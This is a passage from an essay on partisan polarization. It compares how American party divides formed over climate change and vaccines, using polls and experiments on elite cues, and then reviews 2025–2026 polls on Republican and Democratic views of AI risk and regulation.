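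But in those two years the economy also collapsed, and somebody leaked emails from a British climate research center that skeptics presented as proof of fraud. Guber found that Americans' worry about air and water pollution fell at about the same time as their worry about global warming, so some of the decline was unrelated to climate science. Histories of the campaign can show who paid for it and what they said, but not how many people it persuaded.

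### Republican reaction to Democratic cues

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecuła studied news coverage of climate change. According to a summary by Stecuła and colleagues, they found that the organized skeptics received little coverage when the issue was most prominent, after Gore's film. News reports mostly carried messages from Democrats, who consistently supported the science. Republican politicians spoke about it less and were more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, emerged in 2009. A Republican following the news would therefore have had a clear idea of the Democratic position and a vague idea of her own party's.

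Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether cues from party leaders could account for changes in opinion on climate change. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism for each year from 1986 to 2014 and for each quarter from 2001. They used software to measure party cues and other possible influences in news coverage over the same period. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Big Think reports that skepticism rose after Democratic cues increased, whereas changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues.

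This order shows that Democrats weren't only responding to public opinion, but it doesn't prove that their cues caused the skepticism. Events such as a scientific report or a new bill prompt politicians to talk about the climate, and their opponents become active at the same time. *Time to Wake Up (2021)*, a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events. Suppose a Democratic speech prompts a conservative radio host to attack climate science, and his Republican listeners believe him. Republican doubt would then rise after a Democratic cue, even though the host had persuaded them.

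Merkley and Stecula therefore added a survey experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that leaders' cues can make some people more skeptical. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the polls, but it tested only the effect of reading a short text once.

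The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 41% in 2001 to 59% in 2004 and was still 50% in 2005, so Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* can't have started the Republican reaction. Similar reactions occurred abroad. In Brazil, where organized climate denial first appeared in 2007, the writer Olavo de Carvalho attacked the film in a newspaper article that year and linked climate change to left-wing activism.

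### The comparison with evolution

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives doubt climate change because of political messages or because they distrust scientists in general. The study compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also reject despite a scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Years of political argument about climate change but not evolution would produce that difference, while general distrust of science would not.

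Of the countries Tesler compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubt about human-caused warming and liberals' belief in it. His survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not make them less skeptical of evolution.

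The correlation with news doesn't prove that news changed people's views, because people choose how much to follow, and conservatives who already doubt climate science may follow politics more closely. The experiment avoids that problem. It also shows that Republican leaders influence opinion, while Merkley and Stecula emphasize Democratic ones. Leaders of both parties can have an effect, because voters can learn from a party they trust and react against one they dislike.

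Robert Brulle and colleagues also traced much of Americans' concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010 to "the elite partisan battle over the issue", as quoted in *Time to Wake Up*. Stecuła and colleagues describe research on polls from the 2000s that found politicians' messages influenced concern more than articles in scientific journals or people's own experience of the climate did. This kind of analysis can compare several influences at once, but it has trouble separating ones that rise and fall together, as speeches and news coverage do.

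### Dislike of the remedy

Addressing climate change implies regulation, which conservatives tend to oppose whoever proposes it. Some may find it easier to reject the science than to accept the regulation. Stecuła and colleagues report that belief in free markets is one of the best predictors of climate denial.

Support for free markets can't fully explain the partisan divide, because Republicans also supported free markets in 1990, when they worried about warming as much as Democrats did. Republicans are also less likely than Democrats to support carbon taxes and tradable permits, even though these use markets to cut emissions. The left-right divide is usually stronger in countries whose economies depend on fossil fuels, such as the United States and Australia. In Germany, the mainstream parties, including the conservatives, have long accepted the scientific consensus.

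If leaders' cues drove the divide, it should be widest among people who know what the leaders think. Gallup's polls from 2010 to 2016 show this pattern. Among people who said they understood global warming very well, 79% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans blamed human activities. Among those who did not, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the gap was about half as wide. Guber concluded that as people learned about the issue, they also learned which side their party was on. However, people rated their own understanding, and confident partisans may have overrated theirs.

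Krosnick found the opposite in 1997, when the emerging divide was strongest among people who knew little about the subject. They may have relied on trusted leaders because they had no other information. By 2010, the people who felt well informed were probably the ones who had followed the political fight.

Together, the polls, comparisons between countries and experiments are strong evidence that political leaders divided the public, but they are much less conclusive about which party's leaders contributed more to the divide.

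### The same policy from either party

Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman tested how party labels affect support for climate policy by crediting identical proposals to Democratic or Republican politicians. Democrats and Republicans each supported a proposal more when it was credited to their own party. Stecuła and colleagues report the same pattern for carbon taxes and cap-and-trade, a system of tradable emission permits.

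The experiments showed a shift in opinion, like the one Cohen found for welfare plans, but did not test whether opinions hardened. They also dealt with climate policies, and a Republican who rejects a Democratic carbon tax may still believe that the planet is warming.

In a 2012 study, Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet gave 240 adults invented news stories about how climate change might harm the health of different groups of people. The stories widened the party divide over policies to limit climate change, and Republicans who read about some of these groups supported such policies less than Republicans who read no story. The stories had this effect without a party label, perhaps because climate change had itself become a party marker by then.

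Hart and Nisbet's sample was small, with only a few dozen people for each combination of party and story. Dunlap and colleagues mention other studies in which attempts at persuasion reduced Republicans' concern. But tests of the most common message, that nearly all climate scientists agree, have mostly not found this. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports that individual studies have found smaller, similar, larger and reversed effects among conservatives, while the most recent analyses pooling such studies found no difference by ideology. Hart and Nisbet's result may hold for the stories they used, but it isn't typical.

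### Messages that still work in both parties

Većkalov and colleagues tested the consensus message on 10,527 people. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and they underestimated it by 12 percentage points on average. One group then read that 97% of the scientists agree. A second group read both this and that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither statement.

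The table shows the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The last column converts each effect into the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would outscore, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

| Outcome | Effect | Share of control group outscored |
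|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned from the message what scientists think, but their own views barely changed. The effect on support for public action was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra sentence about a crisis did not increase worry, support for action or the belief that there is a crisis.

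People on the political right corrected their estimates slightly more than people on the left, probably because they had started further from the truth. The evidence for this difference was weak with the 97% message and much stronger with the longer one. People who distrusted climate scientists did not respond less than others, which is surprising if distrust makes people discount what a speaker says. But they only had to accept that scientists agree, which a person can do while thinking the scientists are wrong.

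The volunteers were not representative of their countries, and two-thirds had a university degree. Only 362 were American, so the test provides little direct evidence about Republicans and Democrats.

Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer, Neil Malhotra and their colleagues provide better evidence on the parties. They compared the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages, and *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes the results. Several messages changed attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. The message about scientific consensus did the most to raise belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but only by a few percentage points. None of the ten made people more willing to donate to environmental organizations.

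Voelkel did not expect a single message to have a permanent effect and compared it to a session of physical therapy. The 27-country test doesn't show how long the effects last either, because participants answered just after reading.

A Republican messenger can also help. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month of online advertisements aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The videos featured speakers conservatives might trust, including Inglis. In a survey of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' acceptance of the existence, causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points, even though people were free to ignore the advertisements. But the researchers compared the campaign only with no campaign, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the speakers rather than their message.

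Opposing messages can cancel these gains. In research that Stecuła and colleagues review, people who read about the consensus together with a text casting doubt on it did not change their estimates of how much scientists agree. In another experiment, the doubt canceled the effect of the facts when people read it afterward, but the facts still had an effect when people read them last. Most experiments on climate messages leave out such opposing texts.

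Even direct experience has not closed the gap. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed studies of whether extreme weather and rising temperatures change people's views. Some studies found small increases in belief, some found small decreases and others found no effect. In some of the studies, strong partisans responded less to local warming than other people did. Gallup found more worry in 2012, 2016 and 2017, after winters that most Americans thought were unusually warm, but the party gap in worry grew from 35 points in 2016 to 48 in 2017.

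### From shared concern to a lasting gap

Around 1990, Democrats and Republicans were moderately and about equally worried about global warming. Democratic leaders then made it one of their main causes, and Republican voters came to see it as the other side's issue. But conservatives were already campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol a decade before Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, so it is impossible to say how strongly Republicans would have reacted to Democratic leadership alone.

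Global warming now matters far more to voters on the left than on the right. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, 65% of liberal Democrats called it very important to their vote in the fall of 2025, up 12 points since 2014, compared with 4% of conservative Republicans, down 4 points. A Republican politician therefore has little to gain from adopting the cause, and Inglis's defeat is a reminder that doing so could lose them an election.

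The parties today are about as close on general concern about AI as they were on global warming in 1990. If AI risk follows the same path, a party label would do the most damage early, before people know which side they are supposed to be on. After that, even a message that works in both parties leaves the gap about as wide as before.

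## Vaccines: endorsements that moved people

The party divide over COVID-19 vaccines opened in about a year, while the one over global warming took nearly two decades. The table shows the percentage of each party who said they would take a vaccine or already had. The October 2021 figures come from *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), and the rest come from Pew Research Center polls. Axios' *Most Americans don't plan to get another COVID shot* (2024) reports the 2024 poll, and Pew Research Center (2025) reports the latest one.

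| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 79 | 65 | 14 |
| September 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| November 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| February 2021 | Would get one or already had | 83 | 56 | 27 |
| October 2021 | Had taken a vaccine | 91 | 62 | 29 |
| October 2024 | Would get the updated vaccine or already had | 60 | 18 | 42 |
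| October 2025 | Wanted the updated vaccine or already had it | 64 | 17 at most | 47 at least |

Between May and September 2020, willingness to get vaccinated fell by 21 points in both parties, so the gap did not change. It widened over the following winter, when Democrats gained 25 points and Republicans 12. The gap on climate change also grew partly because Democrats moved further. The last two rows are about updated doses, which fewer people in either party wanted, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier rows.

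Politics could explain some of these swings. During the 2020 campaign, Trump predicted a vaccine by Election Day, and prominent Democrats suggested he might sacrifice safety to win. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors* quotes David Axelrod, a former Obama aide, asking on Twitter who would have confidence in a vaccine that had skipped safety steps. A researcher who surveyed 4,998 Americans in five waves that year wrote in the Anchorage Daily News (*How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination*, 2020) that partisans' vaccination intentions shifted as their leaders disagreed. The swings coincided with these disagreements, but the news about the vaccines was also changing at the time.

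The October 2020 experiment by Baxter-King and colleagues is better evidence that leaders mattered. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine made Democrats less willing to take it, which could have been reasonable if they suspected that he would push hardest for a vaccine that had skipped its checks. His endorsement also lowered willingness overall and widened the gap between the parties, but neither happened among respondents who read that both Trump and Anthony Fauci endorsed the vaccine.

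Vaccine uptake among older people at first differed much less by party. Axios reports that when the first vaccines arrived in 2021, the gap between Democrats and Republicans aged 65 and over was only 15 points, with Democrats higher. In 2024, 84% of Democratic seniors and 30% of Republican seniors had taken the updated vaccine or expected to, a wider gap than among adults as a whole. The virus was most dangerous to older people, so they had the strongest personal reason to ignore party in 2021, but that reason weakened as the danger receded.

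### Republican leaders addressing Republicans

Sophia Pink, James Chu, James Druckman, David Rand and Robb Willer tested whether party leaders could reverse the divide in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021). The 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans in the study saw an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders, one by Democratic leaders, or, in the control group, neither. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than the control group and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement.

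By these figures, the Democratic-endorsement group was only about 1% below the control group, so most of the difference between the two endorsement groups came from Republican leaders attracting people. Baxter-King and colleagues' experiment found a much larger fall after Biden's endorsement, so the evidence that the other party's endorsement puts people off is mixed. In Pink and colleagues' experiment, Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were also less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated than those who saw the Republican one.

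Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) quotes Druckman as saying that respondents followed the Republican leaders because they would do what they were told. The effect went along with respondents' belief that Republican politicians wanted people like them to get vaccinated. They may have learned more about what their own side expected than about the vaccine's safety, though this kind of analysis can't establish which belief caused which. Druckman found the result hopeful because more Republicans, including Senator Mitch McConnell, had begun to endorse vaccination.

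Two similar experiments from that spring gave less consistent results. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert giving facts about it, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get vaccinated, while the expert video had no clear effect. With only about 130 people per group, the true effect of Trump's endorsement could be much smaller. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only weak evidence that a Trump endorsement in April 2021 helped. By then half of American adults had been vaccinated, so those still unvaccinated were more reluctant, and political argument had already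 hardened many of their views.

### The same policy from politicians and experts

The American experiments don't show whether the United States is unusual. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues report an experiment they ran in August 2020 with 12,955 people in seven countries: Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One involved an 18-month lockdown aimed at keeping cases down, and the other a 6-month lockdown with fewer restrictions that favored economic recovery.

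The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts that included the World Health Organization. American respondents, for example, read that the plan came from Trump's side or Biden's. The table shows average support among people who identified with one side, from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

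| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Their own side's politicians | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
| The other side's politicians | 0.66 |

People supported a plan just as much when it came from experts or a coalition as when it came from their own politicians. They supported it less when they saw only the other side's name on it. No group read a plan without a source, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the plans on their content alone. It also included no arguments, so it measures shifts in opinion but not whether existing opinions hardened.

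The top and bottom rows differ by about a third of a point on a scale six points long. Respondents preferred the stricter plan to the looser one by 0.77 points, so the content of the policy mattered more than twice as much as the label. In CU Boulder's *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over policy*, Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, said that people care much more about who backs a policy than what it contains, which doesn't fit these results.

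His summary fits the follow-up experiment better. Around the presidential election in November 2020, 2,463 of the American respondents judged a plan for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats' support was 1.28 points higher when the plan came from Biden and his party than when it came from Trump and his, and Republicans' support was 1.41 points higher when it came from their own side. Whether the plan put Americans first or shared vaccines by population changed support by only 0.62 points. The subject was newer and the campaign was at its height, and either could have made the names more influential.

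In the main experiment, the politicians' names divided people most in Sweden and Italy and had practically no effect in the United Kingdom. The United States was not an outlier. When asked about their feelings before they saw a plan, people in every country felt warmer, on average, toward experts than toward their own side's politicians. Flores and colleagues concluded that experts should lead public communication in a crisis, as long as they keep their reputation for being nonpartisan.

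### Trump's endorsement on YouTube

People who say they intend to get vaccinated may not do it, so Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video. It opened with a television anchor reporting that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine, and it included part of a Fox News interview in which he recommended it to people who had voted for him. The researchers chose Trump because, in their survey late that summer, about 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community.

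They randomly chose 1,014 counties where less than half the population had been vaccinated to receive the advertisement and used others as a control group. The advertisement appeared 11.6 million times to about 6 million people, most often on the Fox News channel. They then used federal data to compare vaccination counts before and after the campaign.

The campaign added an estimated 103 vaccinations in the average county that received it, with a standard error of 79. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations to about 257 more. Larsen and colleagues tested only for an increase, since they had no reason to expect a decrease, and found that an increase at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time if the campaign had no effect. If the estimate is right, the campaign produced 104,036 vaccinations at about a dollar each, far less than it costs to pay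 people to get vaccinated.

The true effect was probably smaller than the estimated 104,036 extra vaccinations. That estimate implies that the video persuaded about one viewer in 58, although many viewers had already been vaccinated and only 12% watched to the end. Larsen and colleagues note that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behavior. When the researchers measured the effect on vaccination rates and gave large counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by their looser standard. The difference between the two sets of counties also peaked about two weeks after the campaign and then shrank, so the campaign may have only sped up some vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

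The video did better in counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote. They gained about 259 more vaccinations each than counties where he had won more, though this estimate is also imprecise (standard error 155). Perhaps people in the most conservative places faced the most pressure from neighbors who opposed the vaccine. That autumn, crowds of Trump's supporters booed him when he recommended it.

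Larsen and colleagues describe Trump on Fox News as a counter-stereotypical messenger, because people had come to associate Republicans with doubt about the vaccine. They acknowledge that they didn't compare the video with a nonpolitical one, so it may have worked because it was a good advertisement. Trump also had a reason to praise a vaccine that his government had paid companies to develop, so a listener who only wanted to be right would give his praise less weight than a critic's. His supporters could still take it as permission to get vaccinated. Larsen and colleagues cite a clearer case, in which a military general's support for masks made conservatives more favorable to them.

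### An easier case than climate change

Vaccination had several advantages over climate policy. A vaccine mostly protects the person who takes it, so people had a personal reason to get the facts right. The consequences also came quickly. By early fall 2021, counties that had voted heavily for Trump had COVID-19 death rates nearly three times as high as counties that had voted heavily for Biden. And Trump, the Republican Party's most popular figure, had publicly recommended the vaccine, while no Republican leader of his standing had endorsed climate science.

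The quick feedback on vaccines was of limited use to individuals. The difference in death rates appears in county statistics, but a vaccinated person who stays well cannot tell whether the vaccine was the reason, and most unvaccinated people who caught the virus recovered. Someone who trusted neither the officials nor the journalists reporting the statistics would have learned little from their own experience.

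The effects in these experiments were too small for Trump's endorsement to close the partisan gap. In October 2021, 38% of Republicans were still unvaccinated. A 6-point increase in vaccination intentions among them would have raised the party's total by only about 2 points, even if everyone had acted on their intention. The gap was 29 points. Trump could also have done far more. He didn't publicize his own vaccination in January 2021, and he rarely promoted the vaccine after leaving office, while other Republican politicians cast doubt on it. So nobody knows what a united party repeating the same advice for a year would have achieved.

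The boos are evidence against the idea that voters simply copy their leaders. By late 2021, some of Trump's supporters had come to expect him to oppose the vaccine. As these experiments suggest, a trusted leader can probably move people, but only by a few points, and more easily before his supporters have made up their minds.

### The divide spreads to childhood vaccines

Trump had earlier influenced opinion in the other direction. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 people after the 2016 election, in which reading his old tweets against vaccines made his supporters more hesitant than reading his tweets about golf did. Even so, the parties hardly differed over childhood vaccines before the pandemic. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports the percentage of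 Americans who think public schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83 | 79 | 4 |
| 2019 | 86 | 79 | 7 |
| 2023 | 85 | 57 | 28 |
| 2025 | 86 | 52 | 34 |

Almost all of the change happened among Republicans, and most of it by early 2023, before Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. The most likely cause is the fight over COVID-19 rules, though these polls can't prove it.

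Republicans' views of the vaccine itself changed much less. The share who said its benefits outweigh its risks fell from 91% in 2016 to 78% in 2025, about half as much as support for the school requirement fell after 2019. People can agree about a danger and still disagree about what the government may require, and the same could happen with AI.

Support also depends on how the question is worded. Pew's alternative answer was that parents should be able to decide, even if that may create health risks for others. In a 2025 survey by KFF, a health research organization, and the Washington Post, 81% of parents supported current state laws, which allow some exceptions. Large majorities of parents in both parties also considered the MMR and polio vaccines safe and important. But one in four "MAGA" Republican parents, who support Trump's political movement, had delayed or skipped a vaccine for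 their child (KFF, 2025).

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the federal government cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 to 11. KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults in the weeks after the January cut. At least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the MMR and polio vaccines, which had stayed on the schedule, are safe for children. The parties differed more over vaccines the government no longer recommended for every child. For hepatitis B, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident the vaccine is safe for children, compared with 79% and 28% for COVID-19.

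Kahan used the hepatitis B vaccine as his example of a vaccine introduced successfully without a political fight, unlike the HPV vaccine. A single poll cannot show whether the hepatitis B vaccine's 24-point gap opened before or after officials withdrew the general recommendation. Either way, its quiet introduction did not protect it permanently.

The dispute has also damaged trust in the expert sources that worked so well in the seven-country experiment. In September 2023, 88% of Democrats trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information about vaccines. By January 2026 only 55% did. Republicans' trust was 43%, about the same as in September 2025. The party gap was only 12 points, mainly because Democrats had lost faith in an agency now run by their opponents. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust, but among people who had heard about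 the change, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more.

More recently, Gallup's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) found that more than seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, though attitudes are less favorable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) found that few Americans were worried about measles affecting their own family. Yet CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) reports 2,288 measles cases in 2025 and 2,134 already partway through 2026. It also reports that MMR coverage among kindergartners is 92.5%, below the national target of 95%.

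Confidence in long-standing childhood vaccines was still high in both parties in KFF's fall poll (2026). By then Trump had signed an executive order calling for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots instead of the combined one. The order links his name to one of the vaccines the parties agree on most.

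## What Republicans and Democrats think about AI risk

In American polls about the dangers of AI, the gap between Republicans and Democrats ranges from 1 point to more than 60, largely because the questions differ. People who worry about AI don't necessarily expect a catastrophe, and people who want strict rules may not trust the government to write them. Some questions also carry a party label because they name a party or a leader.

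### General worry

Republicans were initially more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Anderson and Bishop report that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and again in 2023, when their share was 59%, but it had fallen to 50% by June 2025. Because concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans, the near tie that month is weak evidence of a settled agreement. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed older polls and likewise concluded that Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI, while the two parties supported regulation about equally.

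Republicans became less concerned about AI over a period in which their party won back the White House. Democrats' trust in the CDC fell once Republicans ran it, and a similar reaction might explain Republicans' lower concern about AI, but Pew's polls can't be used to test that. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited in August 2026. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives the exact figure as 52%, 2 points more than the year before. The national figure can stay about the same while the parties move in opposite directions, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

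Other pollsters measured how strongly people feel. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI will be for society. Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how concerned they were about AI, with four possible answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll on how serious the risks are. The table shows the percentage of each party that gave each answer.

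| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 89 | 78 | 11 |
| March 2026 | Very concerned | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |

The two March 2026 rows show the same people's answers to the same question. Counting only the strongest answer nearly doubles the gap between the parties, because half of Republicans said they were "somewhat concerned". Pew's question can't separate these levels of concern, since mildly uneasy and frightened people would both choose "more concerned than excited".

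Wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. Eom and colleagues did measure how worried people were, and in October 2025 they found almost no partisan gap. Five months later, Quinnipiac found a gap of 21 points. The comparison is loose because Eom and colleagues used an online panel while Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, and because "risky for society" is a different question from "concerned about AI". YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity provides better evidence that the gap has grown, since liberals became more worried and conservatives did not.

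Republicans and Democrats differ less in what they expect AI to do than in how much they worry about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The gap was larger on employment, where 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### Belief in catastrophe

The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* describes an August 2023 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which Republicans were also slightly more likely than Democrats to think AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (78% to 75%). A 3-point difference in a sample of that size could easily be chance.

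Three years later the order had reversed. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Trump himself had dismissed that risk. If the sample contained about 700 voters for each candidate, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably real. It is much smaller than the gap in strong worry that YouGov found the same month.

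*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Politico poll's headline finding that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. That total combines 17% who called it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate, the mildest answer included.

Words such as "could" raise the numbers further, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully agree that AI could cause it. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when pollsters for the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in early summer whether AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct, 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

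Public First also asked why the heads of AI companies warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half of respondents thought these leaders believed what they were saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. People who see the warnings as marketing have little reason to become more worried by them.

### Rules and a slower pace

Partisan gaps range from 5 to 29 points in polls on what to do about AI. The November 2025 figures below come from Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), an advocacy group's poll of 2,257 likely voters, and the March 2026 figure comes from Quinnipiac. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in May, and Labow reported the answers of 2,140 adults to a similar question in late September. The pause figures come from the Politico poll and compare Harris voters with Trump voters. The last row comes from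 *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More worried that government will regulate *business* too little than too much | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| November 2025 | More worried that government will regulate *AI* too little than too much | 71 | 62 | 9 |
| November 2025 | Developers should have to meet national safety standards before release | 87 | 82 | 5 |
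| March 2026 | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 88 | 59 | 29 |
| May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| September 2026 | AI is good enough, and development should pause | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |

Demand Progress asked the same voters about regulating AI and then about regulating business in general. Most Republicans who wanted the government to leave companies alone made an exception for AI. Dislike of regulation is one explanation for Republican doubt about climate change, so this exception is good evidence that AI had not yet become part of the older dispute over regulation, at least in late 2025.

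Quinnipiac's question produced a much larger gap, perhaps because it asks people to judge the government now in office. A Republican who wants strong AI rules might still hesitate to say that a Republican administration is failing. Among Republicans, 23% said the government was doing enough and another 18% gave no opinion. Among Democrats, both figures were 6%. Most Republicans still wanted the government to do more. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time, also found that majorities of both parties said the government had done too little.

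The share of Republicans who thought AI was developing too fast was 14 points lower in late September than in May, while the share of Democrats hardly changed. Trump attacked "doomers" online in mid-September, which could have caused this difference by influencing his own voters. But the two figures come from different pollsters with different panels. More people chose "too slow" in the September poll (8%, against 2% in May), which suggests that the panels differed in more than their dates.

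Republicans also see more drawbacks than Democrats do in slowing AI development. The Politico poll found Americans split over whether to accept falling behind other countries in exchange for less risk, and Trump voters especially wanted to keep a lead over China. In the poll that Labow describes, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China and US economic growth highly important goals for AI policy, while Democrats were more likely to say this about protecting the environment. A Republican can therefore believe that AI is dangerous but oppose a slowdown because she thinks China's AI would be more dangerous, and an argument about the size of the risk would not change her mind about the policy.

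The number of options a poll offers also affects its results. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options that September, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

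### Trust in whoever would regulate

In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, which means Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Majorities of both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

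Questions like this one measure feelings about governments more than beliefs about AI. A Democrat who fears AI and distrusts the Trump administration would answer "no", and so might a Republican who thinks all regulators are incompetent. The 18-point gap on trust in the United States existed three months before Pew found the parties equally concerned about AI. The gap could easily reverse under a Democratic president even if beliefs about AI's dangers stayed the same.

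### Opinions of AI and its makers

Republicans have also warmed to AI more than Democrats have. In May 2026, Axios reported from the Axios Harris Poll 100, its yearly ranking of company reputations with the Harris polling firm, that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI.

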